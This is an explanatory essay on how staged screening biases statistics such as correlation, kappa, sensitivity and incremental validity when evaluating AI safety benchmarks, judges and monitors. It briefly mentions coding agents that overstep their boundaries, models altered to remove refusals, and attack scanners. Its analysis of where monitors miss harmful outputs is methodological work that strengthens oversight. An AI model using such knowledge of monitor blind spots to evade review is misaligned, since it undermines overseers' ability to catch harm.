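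Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured how well automatic metrics agree with human judgements when systems have similar scores. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the number of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. On one dataset, BERTScore's tau with human judgements was 0.77 over all pairs, but 0.42 over the 20% of pairs with the closest scores. For ROUGE, the most popular metric, they took pairs less than half a point apart, because half a point was the average improvement reported in recent papers. ROUGE's tau over these pairs was 0.08 on one dataset and 0.0 on the other, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. They warn that there were few such pairs, and that there may have been too few human judgements to rank similar systems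 reliably.

In a much larger dataset, some correlations changed sign within a subset of models. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives 4,576 models' scores on six benchmarks, including MATH (mathematics problems) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning). The Spearman correlation between these two, which uses ranks instead of raw scores, was +0.50 across all the models but −0.64 in a subset of 188 (95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.54). The subset is far too large for chance to explain the difference. All 15 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively in the full set, but six of them correlated negatively in the subset.

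However, the 188 models were included because they had public scores for every part of each benchmark, not because they had passed a screen. Well-known models were overrepresented among them. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes, but their own figures leave much of it unexplained, since the correlation after adjusting for size was still +0.32 in the full set and −0.63 in the subset.

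Ordinary filtering probably can't explain it either. The subset of 188 models is about 4% of the leaderboard. Under the normal model, admitting only the top 4% on MATH would lower a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.20, and admitting the top 4% on the total of the two benchmarks would lower it to about −0.43. The 188 models must differ from the rest in some other way, perhaps because developers of well-known models specialised them differently.

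Another of Sha and Zhao's analyses comes closer to a screen. They sorted the whole leaderboard by average score and examined groups of 500 neighbouring models. For each group they calculated an "effective dimensionality", which is 1 if all six benchmarks vary together and 6 if they vary independently and equally. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest, compared with 1.66 for the full set. The benchmarks therefore agreed less among the strongest models than across the leaderboard, as range restriction would predict. But they agreed most in the upper middle, whereas the normal model would put the weakest agreement in the middle, where models crowd together and a group of 500 covers the narrowest range of scores. The fall in dimensionality from the weakest models to the upper middle persisted after Sha and Zhao rescaled every benchmark to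 the same spread within each group, so the relationship between the benchmarks must itself differ between weak and strong models, contrary to what the formula assumes.

Neither dataset is a clean test of a screen. The translation organisers chose systems by their human ratings, which correspond to the later evaluation rather than the first, and they had only a few systems. Sha and Zhao's subset depended on which scores were public. In a cleaner test, researchers would run both evaluations on every model, apply a cut-off to the first score, and recalculate the correlation among the models above it.

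### Safety benchmarks

Safety researchers published several benchmark comparisons in 2026. They compared rankings instead of applying a cut-off, but their results show how strong the unfiltered correlations are likely to be.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept they were meant to measure. Capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked models consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations within each group were frequently near or below zero. Developers had already released these models, so some filtering had taken place, but the capability benchmarks still agreed well on the same models. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept may have several dimensions, in which case two sound benchmarks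 can disagree.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. It ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. W was 0.10, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about −0.20 between pairs of benchmarks. The benchmarks covered different risks, so there was little reason to expect close agreement.

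A weak correlation among admitted models is poor evidence that a screen weakened it. If the tests correlate at 0.30 across all models, a screen that admits half of them lowers the correlation to 0.19, but most of the disagreement between the tests would exist without the screen.

Other results fit the idea that agreement depends on having very different models in the sample. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) scored the prompts from each of five harm benchmarks with every benchmark's scoring method. It tested 13 open models, including three "abliterated" ones, which had been modified to remove most of their tendency to refuse. The ranking was steady at the ends. Gemma-2-IT stayed among the three safest models under every combination, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. The ranks of the six steadiest models had standard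 deviations of at most 0.78 places, compared with 1.30 to 2.57 places for the other seven, which were in the middle and upper middle of the ranking. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions.

A safety screen would remove the abliterated models first. This would eliminate some of the easiest comparisons, so the remaining models would be harder to rank. However, the narrow spread between models may not fully explain why some models' results were unsteady. The three least steady models had all been fine-tuned for medicine or finance, and such models may be safer on some kinds of request than on others.

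Range restriction is most severe in the middle of a distribution. *Beyond Correlation* (Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines, 2024), a study of automatic ratings of sound and image quality, simulated 1,000 points with a correlation of 0.80 and split them into three bands with equal numbers of points. The correlations within the bands differed substantially from 0.80. For normal scores, the formula gives about 0.58 in the top and bottom thirds and only 0.31 in the middle third. A developer that shelves its riskiest-looking models and sends only the most capable of the rest to experts may be left with a band that is cut off at both ends.

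Scores can also vary little even without filtering. One scoring method in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's tests labelled 97% of the responses to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe. They left it out of their model rankings because it barely distinguished between models.

When only a few models are compared, chance can hide the effect of a screen or imitate it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, with R-Judge, which asks a model to judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm were worse at recognising harmless records, with a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation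 of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what unrelated rankings would produce.

Their published scores can also be used for a small version of the clean test. The same 18 models have scores on R-Judge and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation between GPQA and R-Judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe records) is 0.61. Suppose a developer had used GPQA as a capability screen and run R-Judge on only the nine highest scorers. Based on the narrower spread of their GPQA scores, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.47, but the actual correlation is 0.60, almost the same as for all 18 models. For the nine lowest scorers, the formula predicts 0.36 and the actual correlation is 0.40. This is weak evidence against the formula, because with nine models the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9.

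*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a range almost as wide. It uses five models to estimate how reliably a combined score from four safety benchmarks would rank models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate is 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

A developer would need roughly 45 admitted models before the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.51 excluded 0.70, and few developers will send that many distinct models through an expensive evaluation. For outputs, unlike for models, filtering is a larger source of error than chance. With ten thousand reviewed messages, a developer could estimate the correlation among admitted messages to within about 0.02. But if the screen had passed on only the most alarming 1% of messages, that correlation could be 0.29 when the correlation across all messages was 0.70.

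## What changes when verdicts are pass or fail?

When a screen reports only pass or fail, every case it admits has the same result, which is the most extreme form of range restriction. Because the screen's results don't vary among those cases, they can't be correlated with the later evaluation's results, and no formula can recover the correlation.

Suppose a screen checks 10,000 outputs, flags 500 as harmful and sends those to human reviewers, who confirm 400 of the flags. The two stages agree on 80% of the outputs they both judged. But since the screen flagged all 500 as harmful, the agreement expected by chance is 100% × 80% + 0% × 20%, which is also 80%. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0. It would still be 0 if the reviewers had confirmed 10 of the flags, or 490. If they had confirmed all 500, kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined.

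| | Reviewers: harmful | Reviewers: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen flags | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Screen doesn't flag | ? | ? | 9,500 |

The developer knows how many outputs are in the second row, but not how they divide between the two missing cells. If the reviewers would have found 100 harmful outputs there, kappa for all 10,000 would be 0.79. Depending on the division, kappa could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.88, and the screen's sensitivity anywhere from 4% to 100%.

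A different measure of agreement doesn't help. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) compared several alternatives to kappa and recommended the B-statistic. It divides the sum of the squared agreement cells by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals. For the 500 flagged outputs it is 0.80, the same as the raw agreement.

A graded screen would give the developer more information than a pass-or-fail one. If the screen gave each output a risk score from 0 to 100 and flagged everything above 50, the developer could check whether outputs that scored 95 were harmful more often than outputs that scored 55. It could then extend that trend to outputs below the cut-off, though the trend might not continue there. Many classifiers compute such a score before turning it into a verdict, so the developer may only have to save it.

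### Estimating misses from the overlap of two tests

*Capture–recapture*, a method ecologists use to count fish, looks like a way to fill in the missing cells. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If 80% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 80% of the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for two tests that search the same outputs. Suppose one finds 80 harmful outputs, the other finds 60, and 48 of these are the same. The first test found 48 of the second test's 60, or 80%, so the 80 it found are probably about 80% of the total. That gives an estimated total of 80 × 60 / 48 = 100 harmful outputs. The two tests found 92 between them, so both missed about 8.

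The method fails when the screen decides which outputs the reviewers see. If the screen sends on only the outputs it flags, the reviewers can't find anything it missed, so everything they find counts as overlap. In the example above, the estimate is 400 × 400 / 400 = 400, which would mean that the screen missed nothing. If the screen blocks flagged outputs and sends on the rest, the two stages never find the same output, so the overlap is zero and the formula divides by zero.

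Even when both tests run on every case, the capture–recapture formula assumes that their misses are independent. If the tests tend to miss the same cases, their detections overlap more than they would under independence, and the estimated total is too low. In the cervical screening study by Gottschlich and colleagues, the formula would estimate that both tests missed about 3 precancers. Follow-up found 15, although some of those may have developed after the tests.

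Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, found that data from screening studies often contradict the independence assumption. They proposed estimators that allow the tests to be associated if the association takes the same form among diseased and healthy people. The number of people who test negative twice is known, and most of them are healthy, so researchers can estimate the association among healthy people and apply it to diseased people. In AI safety, this would mean assuming that two tests that tend to raise the same false alarms also tend, to the same degree, to miss the same dangerous outputs. It would also require running both tests on every output, which staging is meant to avoid.

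### Why kappa depends on how common harm is

If two judges both examine the admitted cases, their verdicts can vary, so kappa is no longer necessarily zero. But kappa still depends on the screen, because the screen changes the prevalence of harmful cases.

Take two judges who each have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and whose errors are independent. If p is the prevalence and m is the share of outputs that each judge labels harmful, then

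kappa = p(1 − p)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (m(1 − m))

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance that one judge's "harmful" verdict is shared by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 86% |
| 30% | 88% | 0.72 | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.56 | 62% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.13 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.01 | 7% |

The judges' error rates are the same in every row. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 outputs include 100 harmful ones, and each judge flags 90 of them. Each judge also flags 495 harmless outputs, but they share only about 25 of these false alarms. Most of each judge's flags are now false alarms that the other judge doesn't raise.

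Screening can change where the same judges fall in this table. In the first section's table of 1,000 outputs, 47% of those the screen flagged were harmful, compared with 2.4% of the rest. If the judges' errors were unrelated to the screen's, their kappa would be 0.73 on the flagged outputs, 0.26 on the rest and 0.56 on all 1,000.

This problem appears in several recent AI papers. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, compares the verdicts of a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, with those of human annotators. Kappa is 0.85 on a file-reading measure, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two measures where violations are rare. The paper attributes the low values to this rarity, which can indeed produce them. For example, if two judges each flag one output in 100, but not the same one, they agree on 98 outputs and kappa is −0.01.

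But that doesn't make the model a reliable judge of rare violations. In the 100-output example, the judges agree only on harmless cases, so there is no evidence that either can recognise a harmful one. *AdversaBench* (2026) points to the opposite situation in automated red-teaming, where a weak model may fail almost every test. Kappa can fall sharply there too, even if the judges agree about the difficult cases.

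*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa for this reason. But raw agreement is high by chance alone when harm is rare, and the alternatives to kappa that Shankar and Bangdiwala favour also give little weight to rare cases. For the two judges in the table, one of these alternatives, the B-statistic, rises from 0.80 at 30% prevalence to 0.90 at 1%, even though at 1% the judges share fewer than a fifth of their "harmful" verdicts.

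For safety work, a better remedy is to report agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately, an approach Shankar and Bangdiwala attribute to Cicchetti and Feinstein. At 1% prevalence, the judges' agreement is 18% on "harmful" and 95% on "harmless". A developer can then see that the judges disagree about most of the outputs that either of them calls harmful.

### A kappa of 0.88 from a balanced sample

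*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) shows how sampling by outcome affects what we can conclude from a kappa. Maddula gave five small open models 2,100 harmful requests each, many of them disguised with emojis, altered spellings or encoded text. An automated judge, helped by a few fixed rules, sorted the 10,500 responses into harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure and indeterminate.

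To check these labels, Maddula drew 50 responses from each category and gave them to a second automated judge. Some responses came from a sixth model that the main analysis excludes. The two sets of labels matched on 92% of the 145 responses from the five main models, with a kappa of 0.88.

Harmful compliance made up 34% of those 145 responses, but only 12% of the full 10,500 and 0.5% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B. Weighting each category by its share of the full set raises kappa to about 0.92, so the balanced sample doesn't necessarily exaggerate the overall agreement. Kappa rises because two-thirds of all responses were labelled "safe", and the second judge confirmed that label for all 43 such responses in the sample. A human annotator also agreed well with the automated labels on 100 responses drawn uniformly from the full set (kappa 0.85).

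We can learn much less from the sample about agreement on harmful responses from a model that rarely gives them. The second judge confirmed 44 of the 50 "harmful" labels and called none of the other 95 responses harmful. If it behaved the same way on Llama 3.1 8B's 2,100 responses, kappa for "harmful" against everything else would be about 0.94. If it called just 1% of the other responses harmful, kappa would be about 0.44. At that 1% rate, it would still call none of 95 such responses harmful 38% of the time, so we can't use this sample to rule out the lower kappa. Maddula acknowledges that sampling by label shows how often the second judge confirms a label, but not how often the first judge missed something.

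### Verification bias

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that developers choosing an automated judge should compare it with the truth instead of with another judge. It recommends averaging sensitivity and specificity, which gives 92.5% for the two judges above at any prevalence. But to measure sensitivity or specificity, someone has to establish the truth about a suitable set of cases. If people mainly check the cases that a screen flagged, both measurements will be wrong.

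This error, called *verification bias*, arises when the chance that someone checks a case depends on the screen's verdict. It is common in medicine because a biopsy is hard to justify for a patient whose test was normal. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals had the bias.

The screen discussed earlier flagged 500 of 10,000 outputs. Reviewers read all 500 and found 400 harmful. Suppose they also read a random sample of 190 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs and found 2 harmful.

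| | Outputs | Reviewed | Harmful among those reviewed | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 190 | 2 | 100 |

A naive calculation uses only the reviewed outputs. The screen flagged 400 of the 402 harmful ones, so its sensitivity appears to be 99.5%. It cleared 188 of the 288 harmless ones, so its specificity appears to be 65%. Both figures are distorted because the reviewers read every flagged output but only one in 50 of the others.

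Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. For each verdict, it takes the share of reviewed outputs that were harmful and applies that share to all outputs with that verdict. Among the reviewed outputs that the screen did not flag, 2 in 190 were harmful, which implies about 100 harmful outputs among all 9,500 unflagged ones. Adding the 400 harmful outputs that the screen flagged gives an estimated total of 500, so its corrected sensitivity is 80%. The same method gives 9,400 harmless outputs that the screen cleared and 100 that it flagged, for a corrected specificity of 98.9%.

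In general, if N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, and h₁ and h₀ are the shares found harmful among those reviewed,

sensitivity = N₁h₁ / (N₁h₁ + N₀h₀)

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) explains that the share of harmful outputs within each group needs no correction. That share is 80% for flagged outputs and about 1% for unflagged ones, whether the reviewers read 190 unflagged outputs or all 9,500. Only calculations that combine the two groups need the weights.

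The correction can be large. Alonzo describes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had stress echocardiography, an ultrasound of the heart under exertion. Doctors checked for coronary artery disease with angiography in 62.5% of the patients with a positive result, but only 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among the patients they checked, the test's sensitivity was 74.1% and its specificity was 65.0%. After correction, sensitivity fell to 24.0% and specificity rose to 94.4%.

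### When the reviewed cases weren't chosen at random

The correction assumes that the reviewed cases are typical of all cases with the same verdict. The chest-pain study gives some reason to doubt this, because 15 of the 28 patients whose negative results doctors checked had the disease. If the doctors chose those patients because of other worrying signs, the 379 patients they didn't check were probably healthier. The correction would then overestimate the number of missed cases, and the true sensitivity would be higher than 24%.

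Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 10% to 83%. Alonzo doesn't recommend a single value from this kind of analysis, but uses it to show that the uncorrected sensitivity of 74.1% and specificity of 65.0% can't both be true, whatever the unchecked patients' condition.

An AI developer would make the same mistake if it reviewed unflagged outputs mainly after users complained. Suppose 19 of 190 such outputs were harmful. Applying this 10% rate to all 9,500 unflagged outputs would give an estimate of 950 missed harmful outputs and a sensitivity of 30%, even if the true sensitivity was 80%. The developer can avoid this problem by reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs, which is much easier than giving random healthy patients an angiogram.

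If cases have already been selected in some other way, researchers need to know why those cases were chosen. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) recommends multiple imputation, which uses recorded information about each patient to fill in several plausible results for every missing one. For outputs, that information could include the topic, the user's history or the screen's score. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg–Greenes method to three screening tests, which helps when verdicts from several tests decide who gets checked. But neither method can account for a reason that nobody recorded, and de Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from the data whether such a reason existed.

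The checks must also be comparable. In one study that de Groot and colleagues discuss, patients who failed an elbow-movement test were to get an X-ray, while those who passed were to get a follow-up telephone call. The researchers combined the results as if the two checks were equivalent. However, 181 patients who had passed got X-rays anyway. After a correction based on those X-rays, the estimated chance that a patient who passed had no fracture was below the desired 97%. AI safety evaluators would make the same mistake if they had experts read every flagged output but assumed that an unflagged one was harmless unless somebody complained.

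*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studies Garak, an open-source program that attacks language models and counts how often the attacks succeed. In the first part of the study, Garak's own evaluators and a language model judged the same unfiltered responses, about 23,000 in all, so every kind of disagreement was visible. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on 97% in one category.

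They then had another language model verify the responses, but only in those 22 categories. Replacing Garak's evaluators raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, measured against this verifier. These figures exclude the three categories where the two evaluators' original verdicts mostly agreed, which might be because both were right or because both made the same mistakes.

### Two rare finds and a wide margin of error

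Random selection removes the bias, but the estimate still depends on chance. The corrected sensitivity of 80% rests on just 2 harmful outputs among 190. It would be 89% if the sample had contained one harmful output, and 100% if it had contained none. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 190 is about 0.13% to 3.8%, or 12 to 357 harmful outputs among the 9,500. The screen's sensitivity could therefore be between roughly 53% and 97%.

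Cronin and Vickers (2008) studied this weakness in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. In their example of 500 patients, finding one missed case instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which doctors checked about 10%, mostly those with high test results. They measured accuracy by the probability that a diseased person scores higher than a healthy one, which is 50% for a useless test. The true value was 75%. The corrected estimates averaged 76%, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 58% to 86%. A study that checked everyone would have needed only about 100 people to be as precise.

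The reliability of a corrected sensitivity depends mainly on how many missed cases reviewers find, not on the size of the study. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for an HPV test because it had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. In a heart study with 32 missed cases, the corrected sensitivity was 65%, and it would have changed only to 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40. To find 32 missed cases at a rate of 2 in 190, our developer would have to review about 3,000 unflagged outputs.

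### What flagged cases can show on their own

If reviewers check only flagged outputs, they can't estimate a test's sensitivity, because they don't know how many harmful outputs there are in total. They can still compare two tests if both run on all the outputs and reviewers read everything that either one flags. If test A finds 400 harmful outputs and test B finds 300, A is a third more sensitive than B. The unknown total is the same for both tests, so it cancels out of the ratio. The sensitivities would be 80% and 60% if there were 500 harmful outputs, or 10% and 7.5% if there were 4,000.

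Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, show that the same approach gives the ratio of the two tests' false-alarm rates. It also gives the number of extra false alarms the more sensitive test raises for each extra harmful output it finds. If A raises 300 false alarms and B raises 100, and A finds 100 more harmful outputs than B, that number is two. It applies only where harmful outputs are about as common, and it would rise if they became rarer.

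If the tests always run in the same order, even the ratio of the two sensitivities can't be estimated. When B examines only what A has flagged, B can never find a harmful output that A missed, so A will always look at least as sensitive as B. The solution is to randomise which test comes first. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) analyses medical trials with this design, in which patients get the other test and a definitive diagnosis only if their first test is positive.

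Suppose a developer sends half its outputs to A first and half to B first. Among the harmful outputs that A flags, B also flags 62.5%. Among those that B flags, A also flags 83.3%. The probability that both tests flag a harmful output can be written in two ways:

A's sensitivity × 62.5% = B's sensitivity × 83.3%

A's sensitivity is therefore 83.3 / 62.5 = 1.33 times B's.

The method assumes that the order doesn't affect the verdicts, which is easy to ensure with software if neither test receives the other's result. It works even if one half contains more harmful outputs than the other. Van de Ven and colleagues needed this property because, in a trial of HPV tests, more women dropped out when assigned to clinician sampling than to self-sampling, and those who dropped out may have had a higher risk of disease. But the ratio would be the same whether the tests caught 80% and 60% of harmful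 outputs or 8% and 6%, so a developer that needs to know how much harm gets through still has to check some outputs that neither test flagged.

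## How does filtering change the apparent added value of a later evaluation?

Filtering makes a later evaluation appear to supply a larger share of the predictive power than it does. In the example below, the later evaluation supplies 18% of the predictive power across all models but appears to supply 56% among the tenth of models that pass the screen, even though it contributes the same amount in both cases.

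Personnel psychologists call the predictive value that a second test adds to a first its *incremental validity*. They usually measure it as the increase in R² from using both tests' scores instead of only the first's. R² is the share of the variance in the outcome being predicted that a set of scores explains. For a single test, it is the square of the test's correlation with that outcome.

### A worked example

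This example uses the same population that Dunbar and Linn used to show how filtering can reverse the ranking of two tests. The screen correlates at 0.50 with both the criterion and the later evaluation, and the later evaluation correlates at 0.45 with the criterion.

Across all models, the screen alone has an R² of 0.50² = 0.25. The R² for both scores together is

(0.50² + 0.45² − 2 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.303

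The later evaluation therefore adds 0.053, which is 18% of the total.

If the screen admits only the top 10% of models, the screening score's R² among those models is about 5%, and the R² for both scores together is about 12%. The later evaluation now adds 6.7 percentage points, or 56% of the combined R². The table shows the variances behind this change, all in units of the criterion's variance in the unfiltered population.

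| Admitted share | Criterion's total variance | Explained by the screen | Added by the later evaluation | Later evaluation's share of what is explained | Gain in R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.053 | 18% | 0.053 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.091 | 0.053 | 37% | 0.063 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.042 | 0.053 | 56% | 0.067 |
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.024 | 0.053 | 69% | 0.069 |

The fourth column never changes. The gain in R² rises slightly because it is that constant divided by the total variance, which shrinks. The later evaluation's share of the explained variance rises much more, because filtering has already removed most of the variation that the screen could predict.

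Even without filtering, an evaluation's share of the credit can depend on the order in which the evaluations enter the calculation. Hunsley and Meyer's *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* lists this order among the factors that can influence the result. In this example, entering the later evaluation first raises its share across all models from 18% to 67%.

### Why the contribution stays the same

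We can split the later score into a part that the screen's score predicts and a leftover part that it doesn't. The leftover has a variance of 1 − 0.50² = 0.75. The criterion splits in the same way and also has a leftover variance of 0.75. The covariance of the two leftovers is 0.45 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.20. The later evaluation can help only by predicting the criterion's leftover, and the amount of variance it explains there is

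0.20² / 0.75 = 0.053

None of these numbers depends on how widely the screen's scores are spread, so admitting only high scorers doesn't change them. This holds only if the relationships are straight lines, the scatter around the lines is equal at every screen score, and the screen's score alone decides admission. *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs* (Mendoza, Bard and colleagues, 2004) proves that, for normally distributed scores, selecting on a test leaves the regression weights on that test and the leftover variances unchanged but biases every R² calculated from the selected cases.

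A developer can therefore report the later evaluation's contribution as a reduction in prediction error. If the criterion has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, the typical error is 13.0 points with the screen's score alone and 12.5 with both scores. Both figures are the same among the top 10% as among all models. The developer can also report the partial correlation, which is the correlation between the parts of the later score and the criterion that the screen's score does not predict. Here it is 0.20 / 0.75 = 0.27, before and after filtering. *Estimating Incremental Validity Under Missing Data* (2017) likewise finds that partial correlations from selected cases are unbiased if researchers hold constant the variable that caused the selection.

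The developer needs the screen's scores for the admitted models to do any of this. If it kept only a list of which models passed, it couldn't separate what the later evaluation adds from what the screen had already predicted. In the top 10%, the later evaluation would then appear to explain 0.074 of the variance instead of 0.053.

The result can also fail if the later evaluation decides which models go further. Mendoza and colleagues describe how the US Transportation Security Administration hired airport security staff. A computerised test battery passed 48% of the applicants who took it, and an interview, physical tests and a medical evaluation passed 86% of the applicants who remained. Job performance is known only for people who passed everything. In AI safety, the equivalent is a criterion that developers can observe only after release, when the later evaluation has already kept some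 models back. The released models' scores on the later evaluation are then more alike too, so it appears to contribute less than it does. If the release decision halves the variance of the later evaluation's leftover part, the evaluation's apparent contribution also halves, from 0.053 to 0.027.

The developer can correct this by combining estimates from two groups of models. The regression weight on the later score, with the screen's score also in the equation, can still be estimated correctly from the released models and is 0.267. The variance in the later score that the screen's score doesn't explain is 0.75, which can still be estimated correctly from all the models that took the later evaluation, released or not. The corrected added value is therefore 0.267² × 0.75 = 0.053.

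This correction isn't possible if an unrecorded factor also influenced which models were admitted. For example, staff might sometimes have overruled the screen because a model made them uneasy. Mendoza and colleagues explain that the resulting bias depends on how much the unrecorded factor affected selection and how closely it correlates with the recorded scores. If the staff's unease mostly tracked the screen's score, the bias would be small.

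Filtering also makes the two evaluations look less redundant. In the example, the correlation between them falls from 0.50 among all models to 0.23 among the top 10%. Sackett and colleagues found a larger drop in Belgium, where a science test and a general ability test both counted towards the total that decided admission to medical and dental schools. Scores on the two tests had an estimated correlation of 0.46 among all applicants, but only 0.13 among the 1,787 students admitted. Someone who saw only the 0.13 could easily conclude that the second test measured something almost entirely new.

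### When a second test makes the decision worse

R² is calculated as if the developer combined the two scores in the most predictive way. Simpler methods, such as adding the scores with equal weight or using the tests as successive hurdles, can cancel the second test's benefit. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* even found settings in which the two tests together predicted performance less well than the first test alone.

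Equal weighting works almost as well as the best weighting in Dunbar and Linn's population. The combined score correlates with the criterion at 0.549, compared with 0.551 for the best weighting and 0.50 for the screen alone. If the later evaluation correlated with the criterion at 0.35 instead of 0.45, the best weighting would still help a little, at 0.513, but equal weighting would give 0.491, worse than the screen alone. If this weaker evaluation were uncorrelated with the screen, equal weighting would give 0.60. This fits the argument in a follow-up, *Understanding how and why adding valid predictors can decrease*, that the result depends on the trade-off between how well tests predict the criterion and how much they overlap with each other.

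Hurdles can do more damage, because the developer ignores the screen's score once a model has passed. *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2006) describes how an employer must choose which test comes first, how many people it passes, and whether its scores still count in the final decision. The last choice can matter a lot. Suppose a developer wants to release the quarter of its candidate models that will behave best, and the criterion is a score for good behaviour. The table shows how far above average the released models would be on that criterion, in standard deviations, if all scores were normally distributed.

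| How the developer picks a quarter of the models | Later evaluation correlates with behaviour at 0.45 | At 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter on the screen; no later evaluation | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Top half on the screen, then the best of those on the later evaluation alone | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Top half on the screen, then the best of those on both scores, weighted optimally | 0.70 | 0.65 |

With the better later evaluation, hurdles yield only about a quarter of the possible gain. With the weaker one, the developer would have done better to skip the later evaluation and use a stricter screen. In both cases, the developer could get almost all of the possible gain at no extra cost by keeping the screen's scores and using them again at the end.

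### When does a second AI reviewer help?

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another's work, and a second AI reviewer is the cheapest kind of later evaluation. Its added value depends mainly on whether it catches what the first reviewer missed. In two 2026 studies, every AI reviewer judged the same cases, so the results show overlaps that a staged system would hide.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews across 900 review sessions to see which pairs found more of 150 planted errors. The errors were in 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, five in each, which included code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. One reviewer was the same model in a fresh session, which saw only the finished work. The other reviewers were models from different developers.

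The first same-model review found 56 of the 150 errors. A second review by the same model added only 8. Following the first review with GPT-5.4 instead added 29, bringing the total to 85, or 57%. GPT-5.4 found 64 of the 150 errors (43%), but only 31% of the 94 that the first reviewer had missed. If its misses had been independent of the first reviewer's, it would have added about 40.

The benefit may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Of the 145 errors for which Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a different developer, scored no higher than the same-model reviewer. The same-model reviewer's score of 56 was also unusually high; it found 37 and 29 errors in its other two runs. A program matched findings to planted errors partly by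 looking for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 first-run reviews by the same model were in English, which could have made that model look worse than it was.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested an arrangement much closer to a screen and a later evaluation. The first stage was Jev, a fast model that picks from a fixed list of answers and gives a confidence level for its choice. Jev's verdict stood when its confidence was high, and the other cases went to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch checked whether the two kinds of judge make different mistakes, as one might expect from how differently they work. They used 5,003 judgements, such as ratings of essays and chatbot replies, for which they had human verdicts.

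On the cases behind Jev's 84 most confident errors on the graded questions, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. Some of these may not have been real errors, since human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases that had several raters. But the result was similar for a second system, Perplexity's Decider, with 86.5% repeated against 48% expected.

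Adding the language model as a second stage improved accuracy very little. The best combination that started with Jev beat the best single judge by only 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold already knowing the correct answers. That result used the vendors' cheaper language models, but combinations with more expensive ones did no better against the best single judge of either price class. Using two stages was more useful for saving money. On seven of the nine sets of judgements, a combination could match the best language model for less than half its cost.

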